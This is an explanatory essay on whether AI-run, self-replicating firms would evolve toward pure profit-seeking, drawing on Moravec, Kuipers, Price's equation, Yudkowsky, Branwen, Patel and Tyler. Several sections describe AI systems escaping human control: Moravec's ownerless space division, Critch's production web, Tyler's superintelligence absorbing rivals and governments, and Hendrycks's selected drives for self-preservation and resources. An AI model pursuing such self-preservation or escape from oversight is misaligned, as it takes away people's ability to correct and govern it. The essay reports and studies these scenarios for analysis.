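# The economic evolution of self-replicating intelligent firms

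## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

A self-replicating intelligent firm is a hypothetical company that AI systems run without human workers or managers, and that uses its earnings to found more companies like itself. Writers on robotics, artificial intelligence and economics have discussed such companies since at least the early 1990s. Many of them worry that a population of these companies might evolve, though a few welcome the possibility. Profitable companies would multiply and the others would close. Eventually the economy would consist mostly of companies that are good at making money, whether or not they benefit people.

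Two terms recur throughout the subject. An automated firm is a company in which AI systems do all of the work, management and strategy, whoever legally owns it. A descendant firm is a new company that an existing one founds and builds from copies, or altered copies, of its own systems. With these the claim comes down to four premises:

Premise 1: Firms become fully automated, including the decisions that a chief executive makes today.

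Premise 2: Automated firms found descendant firms.

Premise 3: Competition favours the firms that generate the most cash.

Premise 4: Firms then meet human wants only when meeting them pays.

A reader who rejects one premise can still accept parts of the argument. If full automation never arrives, firms will still employ people, who can refuse orders and spend their wages as customers. The conclusion that firms could drift away from human purposes altogether is then much weaker. If firms do automate but never found companies that resemble them, competition would still enlarge some and close others, and a few huge automated firms might dominate. But small differences could not build up over generations, and "evolution" would be a figure of speech. If firms do reproduce, but licences, owners' tastes or luck decide which of them spread, firms would still evolve. There would just be no reason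 to expect that evolution to produce money-seeking firms.

The premise about human wants is already roughly true. Bakeries sell bread because it is profitable, and this alarms nobody because people have money and bakers want it. Alarm requires the further assumption that people will run out of money or that firms will find better customers. Someone can therefore accept all four premises and still expect a good outcome. If the premise about wants is false, because law, ownership or the design of the AI systems makes firms serve people even at a loss, then the other three premises describe only a very productive economy.

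### One invented firm and its first descendant

The financial terms are easiest to learn from an example. Suppose Ines puts $100,000 into a new company, Tern, which translates machine manuals. She owns all 1,000 of its shares and does nothing else. AI systems find the customers, translate, send the invoices and decide which markets to enter. In its first year, Tern invoices its customers for $500,000 and pays $400,000 in costs, nearly all of it for computing power (leaving taxes aside). Its profit, which is what it earned in the year minus the cost of earning it, is $100,000. Cash generation is the money a business brings in minus the money it pays out. Tern's is only $60,000, because customers have yet to pay $40,000 of their invoices. Tern cannot buy computing power with unpaid invoices, and some profitable companies go bankrupt while waiting for customers to pay.

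A firm can reinvest its cash, hoard it or pay it to its owners. Tern pays Ines $20,000. The $80,000 of profit it keeps for reinvestment is its retained earnings. Half of that is still owed on unpaid invoices, so Tern's bank balance is $140,000.

Share value, by contrast, is the market price of the shares, which depends on what buyers expect Tern to earn in future. If buyers will pay $1,000 a share, the company is worth $1 million on paper. This is a poor guide to how well the shareholders live. Suppose a professional translator buys ten shares from Ines for $10,000 and the price then doubles. The translator has gained $10,000, but if she has lost a job that paid $60,000 a year because of Tern's cheap manuals, she is much worse off.

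In its second year, Tern's planning system predicts that makers of medical devices will pay well for quick work. Tern registers a second company, Plover, gives it $60,000 and copies of its own systems, and changes the copies to translate faster and check less. Plover is Tern's first descendant firm. Tern holds Plover's shares and Ines holds nearly all of Tern's, so Plover still ultimately has a human owner.

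Economic selection is the process by which some firms grow and multiply while others shrink or close, so that the mix of firms changes. In a simple example, five quick firms check little, as Plover does, five careful firms check thoroughly, and founding a descendant costs $60,000. Each quick firm generates $60,000 a year and founds a descendant every year. Each careful firm generates $30,000 a year and needs two years. If every descendant does business exactly as its parent does, there are 80 quick firms and 20 careful ones after four years. This happens even though no careful firm has failed and nobody has decided that medical manuals should get worse. The buyers do not notice because they cannot read the languages they are paying for. The result depends on the assumptions that descendants inherit their parents' habits and that there is enough business for a hundred firms.

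Neither assumption began with AI. Economists who apply selection to ordinary companies usually treat a firm's routines, its settled ways of doing things, as the inherited material. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) describes routines as stores of institutional knowledge that evolve under selection but, unlike genes, operate inside governance structures that people have designed. How closely an automated firm's systems would resemble genes or routines depends on how they are copied.

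### Moravec's robot companies

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, worked out an early and unusually complete version of the scenario. In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) estimated that matching a human brain would take about ten trillion arithmetic operations a second, and he expected robots of roughly human competence between 2030 and 2040. Such a robot could turn an instruction as general as "earn a living" or "make more robots" into a detailed program. The science fiction writer Charles Platt interviewed Moravec for *Wired*. In the resulting article, *Superhumanism* (Platt, 1995), companies automate from the bottom up, starting with assembly lines, then bookkeeping, product design and planning, and finally management.

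The immediate problem Moravec saw was that robots do not buy things. People in service jobs live on what workers in farming and manufacturing spend, and that spending falls as robots replace those workers. In what he called the ridiculous extreme, robots fill warehouses with essential goods that nobody can buy. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a modern form of this worry, with several identical firms each choosing what fraction of their workforce to replace. A firm that automates keeps the whole saving in wages but bears only part of the resulting loss of demand, since the rest falls on its rivals. Each firm therefore automates more than is good for the firms as a group.

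Share ownership was part of Moravec's answer. A firm can replace its workers with something more efficient, but its owners keep their shares until they sell them, and they would go on collecting and spending dividends. He did not think that a majority living off the spending of hereditary capitalists would put up with this for long, since it could vote. He mentioned a proposal from the early 1980s by James Albus, an automation specialist at the US National Bureau of Standards, to give every citizen stock in trusts that own automated industries. He himself preferred to tax the robot companies and have the state pay out the money as pensions, while lowering the retirement age year by year towards birth. In *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he described this to Dike Blair as an incremental development of the existing pension system that would end with the whole "original-model"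 human race retired.

On this account, by about 2050 tax would be the biggest single expense of fully automated companies, and most of their income would come from "choosy human customers". Ordinary goods would be too cheap to yield much profit. To pay their taxes, companies would have to keep inventing things that people had not yet tired of, and a company that could not interest anyone would fail. Premise 4 has a benign effect here, since the firms serve people in order to earn money. Less comfortably, Moravec also noticed that competing companies would build ever more accurate models of human psychology and steer their customers with small cues, as adults redirect toddlers.

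He relied on law as well as customers. Robots would have no vote, and legislators would write the law into the machines themselves. A company's reasoning systems would propose plans, and a much simpler set of positive and negative conditioning modules would determine which outcomes the company finds desirable. Those modules would encode something like the whole body of corporate law, including human rights and antitrust provisions, with weights for resolving conflicts between them. A company built this way would not want to cheat, though it might interpret a law creatively, and he allowed for a period of tuning. Because accident or malice could still produce a rogue company, he also proposed "police" clauses, under which law-abiding companies would together cut off an outlaw's supplies or use force on it, and antitrust clauses that would make an overgrown company split into competing parts.

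Platt objected that the police clauses were a second set of rules to deal with robots that break the first set, and that the arrangement still looked fundamentally unstable. Moravec agreed, saying "It is unstable," in a passage that Elon University keeps in its database of predictions. He said everything would depend on how people created the machines and the corporate laws that control them, and he called this the most important thing humanity would ever do.

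He expected a company's research department to escape control. High taxes on large and dangerous plants on Earth, and the need for enormous research projects, would push companies into space. A small "seed colony" on an asteroid could use local ore and sunlight to build whatever it needed, including copies of itself, and send product designs back to Earth. In his scenario, the parent company then goes bankrupt. Its space division now has no owner to report to, pays no taxes, and seldom meets a situation to which its inbuilt laws apply. Those laws matter less and less as the division redesigns itself without human voters to direct the changes. He described the result to Platt as "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

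The 1993 essay describes how such "Exes" (ex-companies, and ex-humans who have given up their legal standing as people) would trade, merge and prey on each other. They would rebuild themselves more often than they reproduced, but each would keep a "constitution" that it rarely altered as the rest of its design changed. Constitutions that worked would spread and bad ones would die out, so Darwinian selection would ultimately shape even beings able to plan their own evolution. Moravec thought that many Exes would stay decent, because an immortal trader with a bad reputation would lose business for a very long time. In the interview, however, he predicted that machines in space would outstrip those on Earth and eventually want the planet, and he did not think humanity would last long after that. This did not trouble him, because he regarded the machines as humanity's children. He put the chance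 that his projection would come true at 50 percent or more.

Some of Moravec's supporting evidence has not held up. He told Platt that European unemployment had reached about 15 percent and would essentially never come back down, but it fell in the following decades. The structure of the scenario has held up better than its dates. Each of his safeguards depends on people on Earth: customers who can decline to buy, voters who can raise the tax, and legislators who can revise the inbuilt law. The orphaned division escapes all three, partly because it is far away and partly because it can mine, build and repair without selling anything to anyone. A group of firms on Earth that supplied one another in a closed production loop would be nearly as free. The tax also has a weakness, which Moravec partly saw. He expected communities that taxed too heavily to drive companies away and learn to tax less,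 but communities competing for the same companies could end up with very small pensions.

He returned to the subject in his 1998 book *Robot*. According to the summary in The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), he now expected that people would own the robot corporations only nominally, and that the corporations would repair, reproduce and redesign themselves at will.

### Are today's corporations already like this?

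Moravec's companies belonged to the future, but Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, thought that creatures of this sort had already existed for a few centuries. *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures* (Kuipers, 2012) took the standard textbook definition of an agent in AI, anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through actuators, and argued that corporations fit. A corporation has goals, makes plans and has knowledge, some of it in databases and most of it in the heads of its staff. It is also distinct from any one person in it. Kuipers's example is Apple, which could not have dismissed its founder Steve Jobs in 1985 if the two had been a single agent.

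Kuipers then considered selection among corporations, which can run out of resources, merge or acquire one another. He concluded that the survivors will be intent on gathering and protecting wealth. Corporations have no fixed lifespan, so they can earn compound interest for longer than any person lives. New ones are easy to create, and they can split or own each other in ways that have no human parallel. In a footnote, he wrote that increasing "shareholder value" really means increasing the corporation's assets, because shareholders who all cashed out at once would put its existence at risk. A corporation therefore has a survival interest in persuading them to leave their money in it. Tern retained $80,000 of its $100,000 profit, and on Kuipers's view many surviving firms should behave similarly. He also imagined the limiting case of a corporation, perhaps in finance, with no human workers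 or shareholders.

The inference from "firms can die" to "surviving firms are driven to accumulate" skips a step. Deaths alone remove the unfit firms of one generation. For the drive to build up over generations, new firms must resemble the successful ones, and Kuipers shows only that new firms are easy to set up.

Kuipers did not think the outcome inevitable. The danger he saw was that humans would be subjugated, as dairy cows are, rather than driven extinct. He concluded from American case law that directors may legally consider employees, customers and the community if they can justify this by the long-term value to shareholders. He also thought that selection might come to favor responsible firms, and repeated the story that Henry Ford paid his workers several times the going wage so that they could afford his cars. This seems to me a weak basis for hope. As the model in *The AI Layoff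 Trap* shows, well-paid workers spend most of their wages at other companies, so a generous employer bears the whole cost and gets only a fraction of the benefit. Kuipers himself expected learning through evolution to be slow and painful.

The usual reply to comparisons of this kind is that corporations consist of people. *Ascended Economy?*, a 2016 post on Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex, describes a company that makes batteries for electric cars. The inventor believes in technology, the workers are supporting families, the chief executive wants a very big yacht, the shareholders are saving for retirement, and the final customer is a mother who buys a car to drive her child to soccer practice. The company exists to make a profit, but hardly anyone in it wants profit for its own sake, and their various aims influence what it does.

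People also limit how intelligent a company can be. AISafety.info, which publishes introductory articles on AI risk, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between thinking faster than humans, thinking better than humans, and getting more done by combining many minds. Corporations come close only to the third. They can design every part of a smartphone at once, but they cannot write an operating system in one minute, however many people they hire. Ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with Einstein's theory of general relativity. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* also argues that companies outperform individuals on work that divides well among many people, but perform at or around the human level on other work.

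This reply seems right about present companies, and Kuipers partly conceded it. In his 2012 lecture slides, he wrote that corporations need human intelligence as a component "(at least for now)". The reply is much less reassuring about automated firms, because full automation would remove the mixed motives and the human pace. In his battery story, Alexander deliberately removes the people one by one. Dwarkesh Patel, in *What fully automated firms will look like*, expects AI firms with populations orders of magnitude larger than those of today's biggest companies, in which every AI can share what it knows with every other.

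The same caution applies to the good record of corporations. Quiet Babylon's 2013 essay *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* argues that profit-maximising firms already are the machine that people fear, but grants that they have broadly added a lot of value to the world. Those firms were made up of people, and it is not clear how much of their record would carry over to firms without them.

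### Later contributors

In 2015 the physicist Garrett Lisi gave an optimistic version in Edge's *I, For One, Welcome Our Superintelligent Machine Overlords*, where machine-run corporations compete in Darwinian fashion and cater to humans better than humans do, "at least for a while". Alexander's 2016 essay used the name "ascended economy" for one in which automated firms, backed by automated investors, trade mainly with one another. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang later called runaway capitalism the real danger. Alexander replied in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), which treated corporations and future AI systems as two types of "non-human optimizers". In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a "production web" of automated companies that slips out of human control, a scenario that *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) retells.

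Others have studied the evolutionary argument itself. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection would give AI systems drives to preserve themselves and gather resources. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, do not find this argument compelling as it stands. Ely and Szentes (2024), in *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, modelled an economy in which profit-maximising firms use AI to produce more AI. In their model, machines that bias production in favour of machines can displace those that serve efficient production. Jerry Davis warned in March 2026 of "algorithmic corporations" that put shareholder value ahead of people, and argued in *Beware of the billion-dollar business with zero employees* (2026) that governments already have the tools to prevent them. In April 2026, Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for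 self-designing AIs* examined AI systems that design their own descendants, where the success of earlier designs shapes the traits of later ones.

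## Can a firm copy itself well enough to evolve?

In the translation example, the quick firms took over because every descendant did business exactly as its parent did. Human companies copy themselves much less faithfully. When a good company starts another, the second is often mediocre, and at least two well-known writers have concluded that companies do not evolve at all. Their reasons have to do with people, so they may not apply to automated firms.

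Closures alone, as with Kuipers's corporations, only remove the unfit firms of one generation. Improvements accumulate only if each round of selection starts from the results of the last. Firms must differ from one another, descendants must share their parents' differences, and some kinds of firm must found more descendants than others. This must continue for many generations, with large numbers of new firms entering the population throughout. A helpful trait must also stay helpful, because a habit that makes money in one decade and loses it in the next will not spread far.

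### The Price equation

Biologists have a formula that shows how these conditions fit together. George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who took up evolutionary theory in London, published it around 1970. It applies to anything that comes in successive generations, including companies. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, gives it in this form:

change in the average of z = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

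Here z is any trait with a numerical value, such as a firm's profit margin (the percentage of its sales that it keeps as profit). The fitness w is the share of the next generation descended from a firm, divided by the firm's share of this generation. A firm whose share doubles has a w of 2, and the average w is always 1. Δz is a descendant's trait value minus its parent's.

Cov(w, z), which Gardner calls the selection term, is the covariance of fitness and trait. It is positive if firms with high margins tend to found more descendants. E(w Δz), which he calls the transmission term, is the average difference between descendants and their parents, weighted by how many descendants each parent has. The average margin changes because some kinds of firm multiply faster than others, and because descendants differ from their parents.

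In a hypothetical population of ten firms, five have a margin of 6 percent and five have a margin of 14 percent, so the average is 10 percent. Each high-margin firm founds two descendants (w = 2), the low-margin firms found none (w = 0), and all ten parents then close. The average of wz is 14, and the average of w (1) times the average of z (10) is 10. The covariance is the first minus the second, so the selection term is 4 percentage points. Breeders call this the selection differential because it is the gap between the average margin of the parents that reproduced and that of all ten.

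What happens next depends on copying fidelity, meaning how closely a descendant firm resembles its parent in the traits that affect success. If descendants were exact copies, the transmission term would be zero and the average margin would rise from 10 to 14. Suppose instead that a descendant keeps only a tenth of its parent's advantage. Its margin is then 10.4, which is 3.6 points below its parent's. Transmission takes back 3.6 of the 4 points that selection gained, and the average rises by 0.4. If a descendant keeps 95 percent of the advantage, transmission takes back 0.2 and the average rises by 3.8. In this simple case the whole calculation shrinks to one multiplication, known as the breeder's equation:

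change per generation = inheritance × selection differential

The length of a generation matters even more than the inheritance. Suppose a human company founds a descendant after twenty years and an automated firm after one month. With an inheritance of 0.1, human companies need fifty years to raise their average margin by one point, while automated firms with an inheritance of 0.95 gain nearly four points in the first month. Better copying makes the gain per generation 9.5 times as large, and shorter generations allow 240 generations in the time human companies take for one. The formula fails over twenty years, because it would add 912 points to a margin that cannot exceed 100. Long before then, the firms would have become alike or cut their prices to compete.

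Fidelity also limits how large a lead selection can build over many generations, which the one-generation formula doesn't show. Suppose every descendant slips part of the way back towards an ordinary firm, whose margin stays at 10 percent. In each generation, selection adds 4 points to the lineage's lead, and the descendants keep a fixed fraction of the total. If they keep 0.1, the lead reaches 0.40 points, then 0.44, and barely grows after that. If they keep 0.95, the lead passes 30 points after ten generations and is still rising. *Natural selection. III. Selection versus transmission and the levels of selection* (Frank, 2011) describes the point where growth stops as a balance between improvement through selection and decay in transmission.

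All of these figures are illustrations, not measurements. Price's equation is true by definition, so it cannot predict anything by itself. Critics have compared it to the footballers' joke that a team wins "by scoring more goals than the other team". Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, notes that many applications keep the selection term but drop the transmission term, and are criticized for it. Dropping it would be a bad mistake for companies, because transmission is the difficult part.

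The breeder's equation predicts evolution reliably only under demanding assumptions. The most important is that the trait itself causes some parents to have more offspring. *The 'algebra of evolution'* (Hajduk, Walling and colleagues, 2020) uses data on 3,808 superb fairy-wren nestlings in Canberra over 26 breeding seasons. Heavier nestlings were more likely to survive their first weeks out of the nest, and weight was partly genetic, so the equation would predict heavier wrens. But there was no evidence that genes for weight went with genes for survival. Some years, and some parts of the season, were better for both growth and survival. Similarly, a boom raises companies' margins and gives them the money to found descendants, but the descendants do not inherit the higher margins, which end with the boom.

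### Two arguments that companies do not evolve

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on AI risk, responded to the claim that limited resources and competing actors who pass on their characteristics are enough to produce selection pressure. He accepted that companies compete, fail and occasionally produce new companies, and asked how much selection pressure this creates.

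Yudkowsky compared companies with genes. A gene that gives a 3 percent advantage has about a 6 percent chance of spreading through the whole population, and takes 768 generations to do it. Only then can another gene that depends on it arise, and a complex organ needs many such steps. DNA lasts long enough for this because copying errors affect only about one base, or letter, in a hundred million per generation. Companies do not copy themselves nearly as accurately. Much of a company's character comes from a few senior people, and "CEOs cannot divide themselves by fission". If a company's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, any selection more than four generations ago has left no trace. Even if companies copied themselves as exactly as computer files, he estimated, they would have had time for ten generations at most.

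Automation could greatly change that last point. A run of 768 generations takes more than 15,000 years at twenty years each, but 64 years at a month each.

Yudkowsky did not deny that bankruptcy removes incompetent companies, which makes the ones we see look better than they otherwise would. He compared companies to stars. Stars that explode soon after forming are less likely to be visible, but longer-burning stars do not pass on their longevity to later stars, so nobody expects to find clever machinery for long burning inside them. He argued that human designers create the clever machinery in companies. A person invents a complicated new way of doing business, which might take a thousand bits of information to specify, and the market then adds a handful of bits by determining whether the company survives or fails.

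This is a strong argument against expecting evolution to build complicated new features in companies, but a weaker one against the fear about self-replicating firms. As a reader commented under Yudkowsky's essay, selection can have dramatic results without building anything, just by making a rare type common. Suppose that one firm in a thousand founds two descendants for every one that an ordinary firm founds. If descendants copy their parents faithfully, the rare type outnumbers all the others after ten generations, the number Yudkowsky was willing to grant. A shortage of generations therefore offers little protection. If Yudkowsky is right, weak inheritance has protected the business world so far.

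In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern Branwen reaches the same view by asking why good companies do not take over the world. Branwen points out that some companies stay much more efficient than others for a long time. If companies could clone themselves, the best would have spread into one industry after another, then lost out to even better mutant offspring. By now every company might be descended from a single ancestor of fifty years ago.

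Branwen's explanation is that companies have variation and selection but lack replication. A bacterium divides into nearly indistinguishable copies, but a corporation's new division may have none of the parent's "secret sauce", and a company the corporation buys tends to stay as it was. A corporation has no DNA to copy because it consists of people. It may not even reproduce itself over time, which would explain why successful companies worry so much about losing their culture and often lose it. Branwen thinks that, new technology aside, the average company is little more efficient than its counterpart of fifty years ago. That claim is hard to check because companies had to reorganise to use the technology.

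He also observes that bankruptcy shows very little about which of a company's decisions were good or bad. A company makes millions or billions of decisions and then either fails or doesn't, which gives one bit of feedback on all of them. The cause of a failure might have been the accountant, the research budget, a new regulation or a headquarters in the wrong city. Evolution can sort out these causes only by trial and error across a great many companies, and only if the survivors reliably copy what they did right.

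### What human companies do pass on

Franchising copies businesses well, at least simple ones whose customers like every branch to be the same. A burger chain writes a manual for running a restaurant, and thousands of owners follow it closely. But the restaurants do not reproduce. Even an unusually successful branch cannot found others. Head office founds them, and it is in a different line of business from the restaurants. If head office models new branches on the most successful old ones, as a farmer breeds from his best cows, the restaurants evolve even though the company that owns the brand has no descendants.

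In research on industries, a spin-off is a new company whose founder used to work for another company in the same industry, which makes it more like that company's child. *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters* (Klepper, 2009) traced the origins of all 725 companies that began making cars in the United States between 1895 and 1966, and of many makers of integrated circuits. It found that better firms had more spin-offs and that their spin-offs performed better than other entrants.

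Detroit was his main example. None of the first 69 car makers was in the Detroit area. Olds Motor Works began making cars there in 1901 and had more spin-offs than any other firm in the industry. Three of those spin-offs became industry leaders. Across Michigan, 59 of the car makers that entered, or 44 percent, were spin-offs. By 1910 seven of the ten largest American car makers were in the Detroit area, and firms there had 65 percent of the market.

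In terms of Price's equation, Klepper found a positive covariance between success and reproduction, along with considerable inheritance. Yudkowsky and Branwen therefore overstated their case if they meant that companies pass on almost nothing. But inheritance may be weaker than Klepper's findings suggest. Able engineers may seek out the best employers, in which case good parent companies select future founders more than they teach them. *Disagreements, Spinoffs, and the Evolution of Detroit as the Capital* (Klepper, 2007) also attributes the spin-offs to disagreements that drove employees to leave, and these founders presumably meant to do something differently. *Scaling Production*, a later paper on the same history, re-examines the whole explanation and notes that Klepper relied mainly on how long firms survived.

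The car industry also had time for very few generations of firms, because most makers entered early. Entry peaked in 1907, when 82 firms entered, and only 15 entered between 1922 and 1966.

*Entrepreneurial Spawning* (Gompers, Lerner and Scharfstein, 2005) found a different pattern among later start-ups. It examined people who left listed American companies between 1986 and 1999 to start firms with venture capital, and compared two accounts of where such founders come from. The first is named after Fairchild Semiconductor, whose employees learned how to start companies by working at a start-up. At least 23 of the 67 firms that entered the semiconductor industry between 1957 and 1976 had a founder who had worked at Fairchild. The second is named after Xerox, whose researchers invented much of the personal computer. Head office declined to sell it, so some of them left to found firms such as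 Adobe.

The data included both kinds of parent, but the Fairchild kind spawned more start-ups. Allowing for size, patents and industry, companies in Silicon Valley spawned almost 38 percent more start-ups than others, and companies that had begun with venture capital spawned 23 percent more. The start-ups from these prolific parents were also the least related to their parents' business.

So the companies with the most children seem to pass on the least of what they make and sell. Their children may instead inherit knowledge of how to found a company and whom to ask for money, which is the explanation that Gompers and colleagues favour. This trait is unusually well suited to spreading because it directly affects how many descendants a company has. In human companies, employees take this knowledge with them when they leave, and the parent usually gains nothing from it.

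### When the staff are software

In 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel took up Branwen's question about corporate clones in an essay arguing that AI removes the obstacle. He developed it with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who research the economics of AI. He mainly argues that people think too much about how clever each AI system will be and too little about how easily it can make copies.

*What fully automated firms will look like* starts with the individual worker. A company with one outstanding human engineer has to wait years for another, but it can run a million copies of an outstanding AI engineer, each with the same skill, judgment and unwritten knowledge, for the price of the computing power. The expense of training the first is spread over all the copies, so very thorough training is worth paying for. The company can also copy managers, or copy a team whose members work well together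 and assign it to a thousand projects. A gifted human founder cannot run a hundred companies at once, but copies of an AI founder could each take a different industry and lead copies of the best available engineers and salespeople, a group that would be the template for a new firm.

If this is right, the chief executive in Yudkowsky's example can be copied after all, and the corporate DNA that Branwen said was missing exists as files. Patel called his essay casual speculation and was 25 percent confident that it roughly describes how such firms will work. That figure covers the whole essay, including its claims about how firms would merge knowledge and how large they would grow. The narrower claim that a company made of software can copy its staff seems much more likely to be true, provided that software can do all the work.

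But a firm that copies its staff does not copy everything that made it successful. Plover got copies of Tern's systems when Tern founded it, but not Tern's customers or reputation. If it had gone after those customers, it would have been competing with its own parent. Patel expects that once anyone can copy skilled labour, a firm's value will lie in its intellectual property and data, such as the millions of hours of driving on which Tesla has trained its cars. A parent could pass such data to its descendants, which may strengthen inheritance within a lineage, but it could not so easily pass on a licence or the luck of having been first in its market. The inheritance of 0.95 in the earlier example is therefore plausible for the files, but for profit margins only to the extent that the profit comes from those files.

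Patel also compares the difference between human and automated firms to the difference between bacteria and organisms with complex cells, which allowed bodies of trillions of cells to evolve. The comparison is odd because bacteria are excellent at copying themselves but, as he says, have barely changed in three billion years. In a footnote, he attributes this to the way they produce energy and the limited size of their genomes. So in his own example, accurate copying is not enough to make something evolve quickly.

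### Does exact copying stop evolution?

Copying can even be too exact, because selection requires firms to differ. Price showed that the selection term equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope that relates the trait to fitness. If all firms have the same margin, the variance is zero, and so is the selection term, even if each firm passes on its margin perfectly.

Engineers have proposed using this deliberately. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) consider it dangerous for self-copying machines to be able to evolve, and recommend suppressing variation. One of their methods is a checksum, a number computed from the machine's instructions that changes if they do. A machine with the wrong checksum would stop building or destroy itself. The 2007 essay discusses a related proposal from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, to encrypt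 the instructions so that one wrong bit scrambles all of them. Yudkowsky thought that tiny machines copied this way could go through thousands of generations without evolving much.

He allowed for one exception, which was that a faulty robot arm might build arms with the same fault even if the instructions were intact, much as a misfolded protein called a prion makes other proteins misfold. This could happen in many more places in an automated firm. Tern's systems will have built up records of past customers, notes on what worked, and instructions they wrote for themselves. If Plover receives those along with the programs, it can inherit a habit that no check of the programs would detect.

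Whether changes accumulate also depends on which version gets copied. Freitas and Merkle describe Luksha's distinction between machines that stay close to an original ancestor and machines that stay close only to their immediate parent. Changes could not build up over generations if every new firm started from one stored master copy, but small changes could add up to large ones if each firm started from its parent's current version. A company that wanted its descendants to be as successful as possible would have good reason to copy its current version, since that one has learned the most.

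A founder who wants to make money probably won't want exact copies anyway. Tern altered Plover's systems because it expected a different market to pay for quick work. Deliberate redesign can supply the variation that exact copying removes, and does so better than random error could. Freitas and Merkle note that designed machines, unlike evolved ones, tend to contain precise patterns that break easily, so most accidental changes would produce machines that don't work. A designer can change many parts at once and keep them compatible.

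AI research already combines exact copying with deliberate variation. Branwen describes how researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained 30 agents to play a team game of capture the flag. Each agent learned within its games from points for things such as capturing flags. After each set of matches, the system replaced agents that did badly with mutated versions of agents that did well. Although the copying was digital, these mutations kept the population from becoming uniform. Points gave each agent frequent, informative feedback, but an agent could collect them in ways that did not help its team. Winning was a slow and crude signal, but it was what the researchers wanted.

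Besides replacing mutation, redesign can make the transmission term in Price's equation positive. If each descendant in the earlier example copied its parent exactly except for an improvement worth 1 point of margin, the average margin would rise by 5 points, 4 from selection and 1 from design. Even if the parents were identical, it would still rise by 1 point. A lineage of firms could therefore improve for a long time with hardly any selection, as long as each generation was good at designing the next.

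This is close to what Yudkowsky said about human companies, where most improvement comes from people's inventions and a little comes from bankruptcy removing weaker firms. But here the firm would copy its designers too. A human inventor's tastes do not spread when her company does well, whereas an AI system that designs successful firms would be inside each of them, designing their descendants, and whatever it tends to aim for would spread with it. Selection would then act on the designers as well as on the designs. It would have little variation to act on if every firm rented the same model, since they would all tend to make the same changes. The firms could still differ in their instructions and records, though perhaps not by much.

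Which habits and aims would spread depends on what the competition rewards. Evolution continues under redesign, but each step is larger and less random, and the starting aims of the designing system have far more influence than a random mutation does.

### One firm or many?

All of this assumes that there are many firms, but an industry can lose most of its firms even as it grows. The American car industry had 272 producers in 1909 and only 9 in 1941, when it was making vastly more cars. As Yudkowsky stressed, limited resources do not sustain evolution unless a substantial part of the population keeps dying and making room for newcomers. His example was a self-copying machine that consumes the whole Earth within a few generations and then sits idle, with nothing left to consume and no pressure to change. A family of automated firms that quickly filled every market could end up in a similar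 position.

Explanations of the size of firms usually start with the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that firms exist to save on transaction costs. If Tern needs a glossary of surgical terms, it can make one or buy one, but buying means finding sellers, agreeing a price and checking the result. A firm will tend to do a job itself when that is cheaper than arranging a purchase, so better ways of coordinating work inside firms make them larger.

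Branwen finds it paradoxical that people praise markets for allocating resources well when the companies in those markets run themselves by command. He quotes the economist Herbert Simon, who imagined a visitor from Mars with a telescope that shows firms as green areas and market transactions as red lines between them. Most of what the visitor saw would be green. Branwen adds that computers keep making planning more effective. Retailers and technology companies already solve planning problems with millions of variables that a Soviet ministry could not have solved.

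Patel takes the same logic to its limit. A firm that can make as many copies as it likes of any worker it needs may have no reason to pay another firm's mark-up, so the first company to automate everything might absorb the whole economy. He does expect firms to become much larger than they are now. But he gives less attention to the other side of Coase's comparison, the cost of buying from other firms. AI systems could also make it cheaper to find suppliers, negotiate with them and check their work. If the cost of buying falls as fast as the cost of organising work inside the firm, Coase's reasoning doesn't clearly predict how firm size will change.

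Patel doubts that a single "gigafirm" is inevitable because of an argument from Branwen, who sees bankruptcy as a slow outer check on a company's fast internal planning. A company can judge its departments by any measure it likes, such as the number of daily users, and act on it every day. It may not notice for years if the measure is misleading, but eventually it has to make a profit. A giant like Sears can take decades to fail, but when it does, its mistaken plans end too. A firm that had taken over the whole economy would no longer face this check, and its planning might become less realistic.

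This argument is a persuasive reason to want competition, but a much less persuasive reason to expect it to survive. A firm with no rivals can plan badly for a very long time without going bankrupt, because its customers have nowhere else to go. The threat of bankruptcy restrains bad planning only if outsiders can still enter the market, and the size that makes a giant firm's planning unreliable may also allow it to keep them out. Patel concedes that the balance could shift towards larger firms as AI improves.

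A giant firm might also recreate selection within itself. Patel suggests that it could give more capital and computing power to the departments that perform well. It could then copy the best departments and close the worst. The breeder's equation would apply better here than in the wild because, as Hajduk and colleagues point out, its assumptions are more realistic for artificial selection, where the breeder's decision about a trait directly causes the difference in reproduction. The departments would evolve to do well on whatever head office chose to measure. Whether that was good for anyone outside the firm would depend on head office, which would not face selection itself.

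Tim Tyler, who writes about evolution and machine intelligence, doubts that there will be a population of firms to begin with. In *The Second Superintelligence*, he is "rather sceptical" of the idea of competing superintelligent companies. He expects the first superintelligence to spread everywhere before it has any serious competitors. A machine with its own goals has a reason to prevent the rise of others with different goals, and its owners can keep its workings secret by running it on their own servers. He thinks that if it belonged to a company, the government would acquire it, or it would become powerful enough to control the government.

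Tyler acknowledges that ordinary companies also have a reason to get rid of their rivals, yet the world is still full of companies. He attributes this to antitrust law, which prohibits cartels and limits mergers. Regulators have done reasonably well against firms that try to hide their collusion, but they have never faced an opponent much more intelligent than they are. He expects the result to be a single organism that fills the world and neither dies nor reproduces. He regards this as a triumph of cooperation over competition. Natural selection between firms would end, and what happened next would depend on the goals of the remaining firm.

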